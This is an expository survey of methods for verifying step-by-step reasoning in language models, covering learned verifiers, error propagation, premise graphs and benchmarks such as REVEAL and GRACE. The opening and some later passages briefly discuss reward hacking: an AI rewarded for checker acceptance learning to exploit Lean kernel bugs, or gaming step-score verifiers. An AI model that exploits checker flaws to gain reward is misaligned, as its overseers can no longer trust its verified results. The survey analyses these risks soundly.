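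Even formal checkers are not perfectly reliable. Lean is a proof checker with a core program, the kernel, that checks every proof before it is accepted. In July 2026, its developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week. Either bug allowed a malicious program to get a proof of "False" accepted, and with it any theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding one of them, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that it created no new danger because such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. The other bug, discovered by Ramana Kumar, was more serious. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), an attacker could exploit it even under the procedure that Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. The independent checker nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both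 the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

Both bugs require a deliberate attack, so they give no reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs. They matter more if an AI system is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof, because training may then produce attacks that no honest user would try. Lean is also among the most reliable checkers, whereas a learned reward model makes mistakes on ordinary text even when no one is attacking it.

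### Steps that are only usually right

If each step in a 20-step chain independently has a 98% chance of being right, the whole chain has about a 67% chance of being right.

The safest answer uses the union bound, by which the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Each of the 20 steps has a 2% chance of being wrong, so the chance of any error is at most 20 × 2% = 40%, and the chain is flawless at least 60% of the time. This holds however the errors are related, as long as the 2% is correct for each step on the kind of chain in question.

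Multiplying the per-step probabilities gives a higher figure, 0.98^20, or about 67%. This is correct if errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at step 3 doesn't change the chance of a mistake at step 9. It is also correct without independence if 98% is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were. People often quote the product without saying which condition they are assuming, and an average over all the steps in a dataset doesn't establish either one.

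Step accuracy alone does not determine how often whole solutions are right. Suppose 1,000 chains of 20 steps each have a step accuracy of 98%, so about 400 of the 20,000 steps are wrong. If no two wrong steps share a chain, 400 chains contain an error and 600 are flawless. If the wrong steps fall at random, about 668 chains are flawless. If they bunch together as much as possible, 20 chains are wrong at every step and the other 980 are flawless.

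The gap between step accuracy and solution accuracy grows much wider in longer chains. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the example of 100 steps at 99% each. On average 99 of the steps are right, but the chance that all of them are is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The union bound gives no information here, because it only limits the chance of an error to 100 × 1%, or 100%. Emadi argues that adding up step scores in training rewards a model for chains that are mostly correct, even though one bad step invalidates a proof. Multiplying the scores matches the real goal but is harder to learn from while the model is still weak, so Emadi proposes starting with the sum and moving towards the product as the model improves.

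The same arithmetic looks more cheerful in reverse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ask how long a task can get before the success rate falls to some level s. With a constant step accuracy p, the answer is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, a step accuracy of 98% gives a length of about 34 steps, and 99% gives about 69. The extra percentage point would look trivial on a benchmark of short questions, but it doubles the length of the task. Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes independent errors, constant accuracy and no self-correction, and they then tested whether accuracy stays constant.

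Each model had a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge from training. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, answering without any written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had an 86% chance.

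To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further when they inserted wrong answers, and it kept falling as they inserted more. Using a larger model did not help. Models that reason before answering didn't show this sensitivity to earlier mistakes.

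The two causes affect the calculation differently. A decline in step accuracy that occurs even when all earlier steps are correct lowers the chance of a flawless chain. Errors that lead to more errors don't affect that chance, because the chain has already failed by then. But they do lower the average step accuracy, so multiplying that average across steps underestimates how many chains are flawless.

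A chain can also reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Chain D reached 14 days with two errors that cancelled, and a reasoning model may notice a mistake and fix it. The 60% and 67% figures concern chains with no wrong step, the case the induction covers.

### How much data a checker needs

All of this takes the 98% as given. If the figure comes from a learned checker, it measures that checker's performance on certain examples, and it isn't obvious when it carries over to others. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) work out what can be proved about this.

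The verifier is a function that takes a problem and the steps so far. It outputs YES if the latest step is a legitimate inference from the problem and the earlier steps, and NO otherwise. To check a whole solution, or trace, you run the verifier on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The first NO marks the first faulty step, and the outputs after that don't matter.

In the simplest version, someone draws training traces at random from a fixed source and labels each one with its first faulty step, if it has one. The learner has a set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. Balcan and colleagues show that

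m = (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

traces are enough. Here |H| is the number of candidates, ε is the error rate you are willing to accept on new traces, and δ is the chance that an unlucky training sample ruins the result.

The proof uses another union bound. The chance that a bad candidate, one that errs on at least a fraction ε of traces, agrees with all m training labels is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m labels is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

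With a million candidate verifiers and ε = δ = 0.05, ln(1,000,000) + ln(1/0.05) is about 16.81. Dividing by 0.05 gives 336.2, so 337 labelled traces suffice. With 95% confidence, the chosen verifier then errs on at most 5% of new traces. The 5% applies to whole traces, so it does not need to be multiplied over the steps. Increasing the number of candidates to a trillion raises the requirement only to 613 traces.

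These numbers are small because a million candidates is a tiny set. A neural network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has about 2^(112 billion) possible settings. If each setting counts as a candidate, the formula gives around 1.6 trillion traces, more than anyone uses to train a reward model. Balcan and colleagues also give a version for infinite sets, which replaces ln|H| with the VC dimension times the logarithm of the maximum trace length. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. I would read both results as showing how the need for data grows, not as estimates for real systems. Both also require the set to contain a perfect verifier, which is a strong assumption when the steps are in English.

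### Why retrying voids the guarantee

The 5% applies to one fresh trace from the same source as the training data. People seldom use verifiers that way. If the verifier rejects step 6, the natural response is to have the model rewrite it until a version passes. Balcan and colleagues give two reasons why the guarantee fails in that case.

The chance of accepting a wrong solution rises with the number of attempts. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model, so that every trace it writes is faulty, and the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of these traces. The chance that it accepts at least one wrong solution is 5% with a single attempt, 51% with 14 independent attempts, and 92% with 50. Best-of-N selection has a similar weakness.

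The other reason is that the model rewrote these traces in response to the verifier's verdicts, and the training data contained nothing like them. The theorem does not limit the error rate on such traces, which could be far above 5%.

Balcan and colleagues define a stronger goal, a "trustable verifier", which for most problems must reject every faulty trace, wherever the trace came from. Retrying is then harmless on those problems, because the verifier will not accept any faulty trace. The problems must still come from the same source as in training. The definition also requires a "gold standard" reasoner that supplies correct solutions, and a finite set of possible steps.

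How much data this takes depends on how many correct solutions a problem has. If there are only a few and the learner receives them all, any departure from them is an error. The learner can then generate its own negative examples by taking a correct solution up to some point and adding a step that no correct solution has there. The formula for simple verifiers still applies, with m now the number of problems. However, the verifier rejects any correct solution missing from the gold standard, and in ordinary language the same solution can be written in many ways.

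Suppose problems have many correct solutions and the learner is given just one per problem, chosen at random. The safe approach is to keep every candidate verifier that accepts all the training solutions, and to accept a new trace only if all of these candidates accept it. The perfect verifier is among them, so the combined verifier never accepts a faulty trace. But it may reject many correct traces until the training data rules out the candidates that wrongly reject them, and the number of examples that guarantees this grows with |H| instead of its logarithm.

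| Verifier | Training data | Guarantee, with 95% confidence | Enough examples for a million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Traces labelled with their first faulty step | Errs on at most 5% of traces from the same source | 337 traces |
| Trustable, few correct solutions | Problems with all their correct solutions | On 95% of problems, accepts exactly the correct solutions | 337 problems |
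| Trustable, many correct solutions | Problems with one random correct solution each | Accepts no faulty trace and, on 95% of problems, accepts at least 95% of correct ones | About 277 million problems |

A better method might need fewer than 277 million examples, but the number can still be large. Balcan and colleagues construct a set of candidate verifiers in which each one rejects its own small group of traces and accepts everything else, so correct examples rule out candidates only one at a time. With a million such candidates, 250,000 examples are not enough to get a verifier that reliably rejects all faulty traces and accepts at least half of the correct ones.

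Some sets of candidate verifiers are much easier to learn. Suppose a verifier is a list of permitted axioms, and any list might be the right one. Then n axioms give 2^n candidates, but the amount of data needed grows only with n. The learner permits only the axioms that appear in the correct solutions it was given.

### Trading one kind of mistake for another

A verifier that must never accept a faulty step is hard to learn, so *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be gained by tolerating a few mistakes. It distinguishes soundness mistakes, where the verifier accepts a wrong step, from completeness mistakes, where it rejects a correct one. Soundness mistakes are usually worse because the model goes on to build on the wrong step, whereas after a completeness mistake it can try again.

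The 2026 paper also drops the assumption of a fixed source of traces. The verifier faces problems and traces in any order, even one chosen to fool it, and learns the correct verdict after each. It is judged by its total number of mistakes. If wrongly accepting a trace counts the same as wrongly rejecting one, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so with a million candidates it makes at most 19 mistakes. If soundness mistakes (wrong acceptances) are forbidden, it can make 999,999 mistakes in the worst case.

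Allowing a single soundness mistake greatly reduces the number of mistakes a verifier can make in the worst case. In the worst case for the strict rule, each candidate rejects exactly one step and accepts all others. A verifier that may never accept the bad step has to reject every step it hasn't yet seen labelled, and it can be wrong 999,999 times. A verifier allowed one soundness mistake accepts every step until it is wrong once, and that mistake identifies the bad step. For any set of a million candidates, the paper's general bound is 1,413 total mistakes if one soundness mistake is allowed, and 181 if two are allowed.

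Whether the exchange is worth making depends on what the verifier is trying to learn. In puzzles such as getting a farmer and some animals across a river, a verifier can learn the legal moves by accepting only those it knows to be legal, and perfect soundness adds no mistakes. At the other extreme, Balcan and colleagues describe an infinite set of candidates for which the number of mistakes has no limit until the soundness allowance reaches a threshold.

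### Building reliable solutions from unreliable steps

The second half of *Verify to Amplify* uses such a verifier to help a model write correct solutions. Suppose a model has at least a 50% chance of writing a correct next step after any correct beginning. Its chance of writing 20 correct steps in a row could be as low as 0.5^20, about one in a million. If a perfect verifier checks each step as the model writes it, and the model tries again after every rejection, 12 tries per step are enough to finish the solution at least 95% of the time, using at most 240 sampled steps. The same method works with several models, even if one is good only at the calculus in a problem and another only at the geometry.

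With a learned verifier, the combined system outputs either a solution or "I don't know". The number of soundness mistakes the verifier makes limits how often the system gives a wrong solution, while completeness mistakes mostly add to the "I don't know" answers. For example, suppose the verifier makes at most 1 soundness mistake and 99 completeness mistakes over its lifetime, and the designers train for a combined error rate of 5%. The system then gives a wrong solution to at most 0.05% of problems. If the verifier makes no soundness mistakes, the system gives no wrong solutions.

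This guarantee still holds when the model retries rejected steps, because training includes the retries. The verifier learns from the steps that the model proposes in response to the verifier's own verdicts, with an expert supplying the correct labels. Balcan and colleagues prove that training on recordings of the model's sessions with a perfect verifier can't replace this in general. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so the recordings never include what the model does after a wrongful rejection. In their construction, a wrongful rejection leads the model to start proposing a particular wrong step that isn't in the recordings. The learned verifier must then either reject many correct steps or accept wrong ones at a much higher rate than it would after interactive training.

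Lightman and colleagues did something similar in practice when they kept collecting labels on wrong solutions that their latest reward model had scored highly. But the theorem assumes a fixed model, which may react to verdicts within a problem but carries nothing over to the next one. Training the policy on the verifier's scores breaks that assumption, so the guarantee does not cover this use of step scores, where reward hacking is the main worry.

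### Correct steps that never reach an answer

Chain C is also a problem for this theory. Balcan and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that their framework does not explicitly verify whether a trace "completes" the proof. A trace consisting of the single line "A box holds 28 tablets" contains no faulty step, so a perfect verifier accepts it. Trustable verifiers can do better, but only because of their training data. If the gold-standard solutions all answer the question, a verifier that accepts only those solutions will reject a legitimate step that leads nowhere.

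The 2026 paper has the same gap and suggests that it matters more for proofs than for tasks such as checking that no action in a plan is unsafe. Its result about combining a model with a verifier assumes that the model can extend any correct beginning into a correct solution. Balcan and colleagues say that this assumption fits best when the expert's labels require progress as well as logic, as a teacher's would when grading homework. If the labels cover only logic, a model could fill all 20 steps with true arithmetic about tablets. The theorem would still hold even though the system returned a solution that never reached an answer.

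## How an early error carries through valid steps

In chain B, the model misreads the size of Mrs Ito's box as 24 tablets, divides by her dose of 2 a day and concludes that the box lasts 12 days. Both the box size and the conclusion are wrong, but the model made only one mistake. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls the false box size a native error, because the fault lies in the step itself. It calls the conclusion an accumulation error, which is a valid step that relies on an earlier wrong one. With the correct box size of 28, the same division gives the right answer.

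Accumulation errors are common. In the mathematical solutions that Mukherjee and colleagues collected, 764 steps contained a new error and 741 were wrong only because they relied on an earlier one.

### Labelling the steps after a mistake

Anyone who labels steps has to decide how to treat valid steps that follow a mistake. Suppose chain B had one more line, in which the model corrected itself. Four possible rules would label its last three steps as follows.

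| Step | Stop at the first error | Every later step is wrong | Judge each step on its own | Wrong only if it builds on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A box holds 24 tablets. | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 24 / 2 = 12, so the box lasts 12 days. | No label | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Wait, a box holds 28 tablets, so it lasts 14 days. | No label | Wrong | Correct | Correct |

Labellers who stop at the first error, as those for PRM800K mostly did, don't have to decide how to score the steps after it. But a reward model trained only on such labels gets no examples of how to score those steps.

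*The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels each step by whether the solution up to that point contains an error, so every step after the first error is marked wrong. This is consistent and suits a search for the first error, but it gives the self-correction in the table the same label as the mistake.

Judging each step on its own has the opposite problem. A reward model that learned to judge steps this way perfectly would give chain B's conclusion a high score, and anyone who ranked solutions by the score of their last step would accept its answer of 12 days.

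*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find wrong steps in reasoning about audio recordings. It has an explicit rule for labeling steps that come after a mistake. Such a step is wrong if it introduces a new error, uses the earlier error as a factual premise or takes the reasoning further along the wrong path. It is correct if it is valid in its immediate context and only restates or organizes what the model has already written. The benchmark has 3,872 chains of thought with 23,497 steps, 41% of which are wrong. First errors cluster around steps 2 and 3, so the rule affects many labels.

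An inherited error also keeps the type of the original error. If a model reports a dog bark that isn't in the recording and later chooses an answer because of it, both steps count as errors about whether a sound exists, and the later step does not count as a reasoning error.

Under this rule the conclusion of chain B is wrong, but a line that only repeated "So the box holds 24 tablets" could count as correct even though it is false. The instructions for the language models that made the first round of labels add that a false claim counts as an error only if a later step relies on it or it appears in the final answer. The same sentence can therefore be an error in one chain and not in another, depending on what follows it. That works for a benchmark of finished chains, but a process reward model that scores each step as it appears has no later steps to check.

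The choice of rule matters more for reasoning models because they often correct their own mistakes. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three public process reward models on solutions with correct final answers, some with no wrong steps and others with a mistake that a later step corrected. Accuracy at recognizing solutions as correct fell on the self-corrected ones, from 98% to 88% for the Qwen team's model, from 93% to 59% for Skywork's and from 79% to 27% for Math-Shepherd's.

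Yang and colleagues then had a language model label new training data under the rule in the last column of the table, which counts a step as wrong if it builds on a mistake and right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on these labels reached an F1 of 82.8% at classifying individual steps, compared with 76.8% for the next best model. Part of that lead may come from the labels, since the older models were trained to treat the steps after a mistake differently.

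To apply this rule, a labeller must know which earlier steps each step relies on. The labeller can't work this out from the order of the steps alone, because a step can come after a mistake without relying on it.

### Tracing wrong premises through a graph

Mukherjee and colleagues make the dependencies explicit. In a premise-augmented reasoning chain, each step has links to its premises, which they define as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The steps and links form a graph. The method works as follows:

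1. A language model reads the question, the steps so far and the next step, and lists the next step's premises.
2. The model looks for mathematical errors in the step by itself, and for logical errors by comparing the step with its premises and nothing else.
3. A program follows the links and marks an accumulation error wherever a step passed these checks but has a wrong premise.

The conclusion of chain B has two premises, the dose of 2 a day and the box of 24. It passes the checks, but the program then marks it because the box size is wrong. The program only carries forward errors that the model has already found, so if the model misses the wrong box size, the conclusion passes unmarked.

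To test the method, the researchers built PERL, a dataset of 607 solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the solutions. Of these, 203 were correct and 214 reached a wrong answer. The other 190 were correct until GPT-4o inserted an error and adjusted the later steps to fit. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with the premise labels in 4 of them and the error labels in 5.

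Finding premises was the easier part of the task. Recall, the share of a step's premises that a model finds, matters most because a step can't be verified with a premise missing, while an extra premise does little harm. Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of 96% to 98% on the four datasets and GPT-4o had 90% to 94%, but the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B had only 60% to 73%.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that models identified errors more accurately, by 6 to 16 percentage points, when they checked each step against its premises instead of everything written so far. However, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 5 points on the MATH problems.

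| Model | What it saw | Accuracy on correct steps | On native errors | On accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The jump on accumulation errors comes partly from a change in the task. Without the graph, the model has to recognize an inherited error itself, while with the graph a program infers it from the other verdicts. Replacing the models' own premises with those from o1-preview made little difference, so most of the remaining misses probably come from native errors that the model overlooked.

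The method also raises more false alarms. On the steps of correct MATH solutions, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 78%. Every model did better on errors inserted by GPT-4o than on natural ones, so benchmarks built from inserted errors probably overestimate how well error detectors perform.

### Keeping each claim with a probability

The graph method treats each verdict as certain, so if the model wrongly rejects step 2, the method labels every valid step that depends on step 2 an accumulation error. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue et al., 2025) uses probabilities instead. Its method, ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), relies on an entailment model, which estimates the probability that a claim follows from a set of premises. The entailment model can be an ordinary language model that chooses a label on a scale from "very likely"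 (scored as 1) to "very unlikely" (scored as 0).

ARES divides the text into base claims, which come from the context, and derived claims, which the policy model wrote. It then makes many runs through the chain. Each run has these steps:

1. Keep each base claim with a probability set in advance, which was 0.95 in the main experiments.
2. Ask the entailment model how likely the next derived claim is, given only the claims kept so far, and record the answer.
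3. Keep the derived claim with that probability, and otherwise drop it.
4. Go back to step 2 until the chain ends.

A claim's score is the average of its recorded probabilities over N runs. This average estimates an exact score, which would take too long to compute because it sums over every combination of kept and dropped claims. Twenty earlier claims give about a million combinations.

Here is how ARES would treat chain B, with made-up numbers. Suppose every run keeps the leaflet's statements and the steps about the dose. The entailment model gives "A box holds 24 tablets" a probability of 0.1, because the leaflet gives 28. About a tenth of the runs therefore keep this claim. In those runs, the conclusion that the box lasts 12 days gets 0.95, and in the others it gets 0.05. Its score is

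0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14

A checker that accepted all the earlier steps as premises would have given the conclusion 0.95.

The number of runs needed comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. For one claim, the chance that the average is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). By the union bound, the chance that this happens for any of m derived claims is at most m times as large. Requiring that chance to be no more than δ gives

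N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

For 10 derived claims, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is ln(400) / 0.02, or 300 runs after rounding up. A chain of 100 derived claims needs only 415 runs, but halving ε to 0.05 for the original 10 claims raises the number to 1,199. In practice, ARES makes far fewer calls to the entailment model than the theoretical number, because it reuses the answer whenever the same premises and claim recur. You et al. measured between 3% and 31% of that number.

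The guarantee covers only sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates are within ε of the scores that an exact calculation would give with the same entailment model and base claims. If the entailment model assigns a high probability to a bad inference, more runs only estimate the wrong score more precisely. ARES also assumes that its base claims have already been checked by some other means. So a certified score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true, and it gives much weaker assurance than the induction argument, which needs every step to be valid.

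The experiments measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps. The table compares ARES with a language-model judge that reads the whole chain at once and with a method that checks each claim in turn but accepts all earlier claims as premises.

| Benchmark | Language model used | ARES | Judge of the whole chain | Checker that accepts all earlier claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
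| ClaimTrees | GPT-4o-mini | 90.3% | 62.8% | 49.1% |
| ClaimTrees | Qwen3-4B | 72.3% | 50.2% | 48.0% |
| PRMBench | GPT-4o-mini | 64.0% | 64.3% | 59.6% |
| PRMBench | Qwen3-4B | 63.6% | 67.5% | 64.1% |
| DeltaBench | GPT-4o-mini | 70.8% | 38.1% | 69.9% |
| DeltaBench | Qwen3-4B | 49.8% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

ClaimTrees is a synthetic dataset that You and colleagues made to contain inherited errors. Its chains use abstract rules such as "H3 → AZ", which lets a model derive AZ from H3. The researchers leave out one rule that the chain needs, so the step that uses it and all later steps are unsound. In one example, a step derives SG by a rule that doesn't exist, and the next step derives C6 from SG by a rule that does. ARES gave the C6 step a score of 0, while the other two methods in the table gave it 1. With GPT-4o-mini on 50-step chains, ARES still reached about 89% if it kept all the base claims,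 while the judge reached 39%.

On PRMBench, a benchmark for process reward models that pairs original solutions with altered ones, ARES did not beat the judge. The ARES paper explains that existing datasets contain few propagated errors and don't always label them. The point about labels is more convincing than the one about scarcity, since about half the wrong steps in PERL were propagated errors. If a benchmark labels steps that follow validly from a mistake as correct, a method designed to flag them scores lower for doing so.

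On DeltaBench, which contains long chains from reasoning models, ARES far outperformed the judge when both used GPT-4o-mini. But the checker that accepts all earlier claims did almost as well as ARES, so most of the gain seems to come from checking one claim at a time, and little from dropping doubtful premises.

### Finding where an error began

The premise graph and ARES rely on a wrong step looking wrong when a checker compares it with what came before. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, study errors that look plausible at first and become visible only later. In one example, the question is how the insulin-producing cells of a 10-year-old boy with diabetes were damaged. At step 2 the model commits to a cause without enough support. Steps 3 and 4 give reasonable accounts of genetic risk and immune cells, and step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing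 beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a diuretic. A checker that works forward through the chain flags step 5, but the annotated error is at step 2.

The PRO method (Progression-aware Reasoning Origin) checks each step in two directions. The incoming check tests whether the question and the accepted earlier steps support the step. The outgoing check tests whether the step is a sound basis for the next one. If a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, PRO splits that step and the next into smaller pieces and checks again. The earliest remaining failure shows where the error became visible.

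PRO then looks for the error's origin. A language model proposes up to five candidate steps, always including the one where the error became visible. PRO rewrites each candidate and tests whether the repaired version passes both checks. Finally, the model uses the results to choose the most likely origin.

Wang and colleagues used four language models to compare PRO with Graph of Verification, a method that only checks forward, on two natural-language reasoning sets. On 400 grade-school solutions from ProcessBench, PRO's rate of locating the first error was 0 to 6 percentage points higher, depending on the model. On MedReason, a set of 450 medical chains, half with an inserted error, its rate was 8 to 15 points higher. But PRO also wrongly rejected 2 to 11 points more of the correct medical chains, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it accepted fewer than half of them.

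PRO's advantage over Graph of Verification grew with the depth of the reasoning in a controlled arithmetic task by Wang and colleagues. PRO scored slightly lower at the smallest depth, 98.4% compared with 99.4%, but higher at the greatest depth, 56.5% compared with 46.6%. This fits the explanation that errors become harder to trace as more steps separate the origin from the visible failure. The medical example is less clear, because it's hard to see how a premature claim about a cause would lead a model to name the wrong drug. Step 5 could contain a second mistake.

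The outgoing check also isn't enough by itself. With Qwen2.5-32B on ProcessBench, the full method located 68% of first errors, and a version without its three additions located 56%. Keeping the outgoing check but removing the finer re-examination lowered the figure to 51%, and removing the final choice among candidates instead lowered it to 45%. The outgoing check flags possible errors that the rest of the method has to sort out.

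The same experiments include an independent test of the premise graph on ProcessBench solutions. With two of the four models, using the graph located more first errors than having a judge read the whole solution, and with the other two it located fewer. Knowing a step's premises helps a checker with inherited errors, but the checker still has to recognize the original mistake, and PRO's results suggest that it sometimes has to read further into the solution to do so.

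## How steps depart from the material the model was given

In chain B, the model misread the size of Mrs Ito's box, and a checker can find this mistake only by comparing the step with the leaflet. Two benchmarks measure how often language models make such mistakes and how well other models find them. REVEAL (2024) labels separately whether evidence supports a step and whether the step follows logically. GRACE (2026) covers reasoning about documents given to the model.

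### Separate labels for support and logic

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a dataset of 1,002 chains of thought that three language models wrote in answer to 704 questions. Annotators labelled each of the 3,360 steps as introducing a fact, drawing an inference or, in a few cases, both. They compared each fact with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs. When judging an inference, they assumed that all the facts were true and considered only whether the step followed from the question and the earlier steps. Under these rules, the division in chain B would be logically correct, and the false box size would count only against the step that introduced it.

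Of the 1,002 chains, 77.3% had at least one step that lacked full support, while only 18.5% had a logically incorrect step. A perfect checker of logic alone would therefore have passed about four chains in five. Only 200 chains were correct on both counts.

The 77.3% overstates how often the models were wrong. The models answered from memory, and the researchers retrieved the Wikipedia paragraphs afterwards, so a true step could lack support because the search missed the right page. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that only 19 were false. Also, about a quarter of the questions asked for rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week, which Wikipedia seldom covers.

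An unsupported claim is a more serious problem when the task supplies the document. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* that if an answer is meant to rest on a designated document, a true statement from outside it is still unsupported. In an open search, failing to find a source for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

REVEAL also showed that checking support and checking logic are different skills. A model trained to decide whether one text supports another scored highest at judging support (88.4) and lowest at judging logic (47.3). Lee and Hockenmaier found only a weak correlation between the checkers' scores on the two tasks.

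Newer models do very well at checking facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports scores of 96.6 for GPT-4o and 95.5 for o1 on the REVEAL claims in a later fact-checking collection. But REVEAL's evidence paragraphs average about 100 words, and claims are harder to check when the evidence is spread over many passages.

### How Pham and colleagues built GRACE

Pham and colleagues took questions from four existing datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, for example to get from a footballer to his club, from the club to its city and from the city to its airport. ReClor, from American graduate admission tests, and LogiQA, from Chinese civil service exams, pair a short passage with a multiple-choice question about what it implies. Filtering removed more than half of the exam questions, mostly because they depended on something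 outside the passage, as do questions about which new finding would weaken an argument. It is unclear what being faithful to the passage would mean for such questions.

Ten models answered the questions. Eight were open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All ten were instructed to reason step by step, use only the supplied references and cite them. They wrote about 160,000 chains with more than 640,000 steps.

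The researchers did not start with a list of error types. They derived one from the errors:

1. Qwen3.5-27B read a sample of the steps, described any fault in its own words and added a few short tags, such as "fabricated entity". It flagged more than 30,000 steps.
2. A second model turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers, and a clustering program grouped them. It placed 86% of the descriptions in 138 clusters and left out the rest.
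3. The researchers merged clusters by hand when the underlying error was the same, which eventually left eight categories.

This worked well for mistakes about documents but not for mistakes of deduction. Criticisms of bad inferences tend to sound alike, so 10,700 descriptions ended up in one cluster, "Formal Logical Fallacy". Pham and colleagues reran the procedure on about 11,000 of these errors with a prompt that extracted the logical form of each one. They then merged the resulting 53 clusters into four categories.

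The researchers later repeated the whole process with Gemma-4-31B as the critic and arrived at the same eight categories. That is reassuring, and the categories are useful, but merging clusters into categories leaves room for judgement, and another team might have chosen different ones. In the repeat, a cluster called "Direct Contextual Contradiction" went under "wrong argument reading", although GRACE also has a category called "contradiction". When the researchers sorted Gemma's criticisms into the original clusters, 13.3% of the deductive errors it flagged counted as reversed reasoning, compared with 25.7% of those Qwen flagged.

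### The eight categories

The tablet leaflet can illustrate all eight if we add two sentences, one saying that some patients feel dizzy and another saying that older patients clear the drug slowly and should therefore take less. The example steps below are invented.

| Track | Category | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Groundedness violation | Makes a claim that no reference supports | "Patients take the tablets with food." |
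| Grounding | Contradiction | Opposes an explicit statement | "A box holds 24 tablets." |
| Grounding | Confusion | Attaches a stated fact to the wrong person or thing | "Patients over 65 take 2 tablets twice a day, and younger adults take half of that." |
| Grounding | Evidence neglect | Treats information as missing when it is there, or loses track of a change | "The leaflet doesn't give the size of a box." |
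| Inference | Reversed reasoning | Turns a logical or causal relationship around | "Mr Sato takes half the adult dose, so he must be over 65." |
| Inference | Wrong argument reading | Mistakes what the argument claims | "The leaflet's conclusion is that older patients clear the drug slowly." |
| Inference | Rule violation | Ignores or breaks a stated rule | "Mrs Ito is 70, so she takes 4 tablets a day." |
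| Inference | Overreaching claim | Concludes more than the premises support | "Mrs Ito will feel dizzy." |

Pham and colleagues apply the grounding categories to the two Wikipedia datasets and the inference categories to the two exam datasets, because at least 97% of the errors they found in each dataset were of the matching kind.

A validity check can catch reversed reasoning and overreaching claims if the chain states the premise. If the model writes that some patients feel dizzy and then that Mrs Ito will, the second claim doesn't follow from the first. A validity check can miss grounding errors because the premise itself is wrong and everything after it may be valid. Rule violations are less clear-cut because they include ignoring a rule. An annotator might therefore flag the last step of chain C, which leaves out the age rule but states nothing false.

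Groundedness violations made up 46% of the errors in the grounding part of the test set. In one, the model had to find where the film director Mario Bava died. It wrote that the references didn't give the place, but chose Rome because the film was Italian and the only Polish embassy in the references was there.

That model may not have had a better option. Pham and colleagues argue that every unfaithful step in GRACE is a genuine failure of reasoning, because the model had all the reference documents. But Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, used a language model to look for a path of supported facts from each question to its answer, and found none for 10.8% of MuSiQue's training questions and 4.5% of 2WikiMultiHopQA's. GRACE draws on the same training questions, though only the longer ones from MuSiQue. If the passages don't contain the answer, a model has to decline, guess or use outside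 knowledge. A guess stated as fact is still unfaithful, but the dataset is part of the cause.

### How often steps were unfaithful

Three open models judged whether each step in every chain was faithful, and all three agreed on 79% of the steps. Pham and colleagues drew the training set from chains with high agreement and the test set from chains on which the models disagreed.

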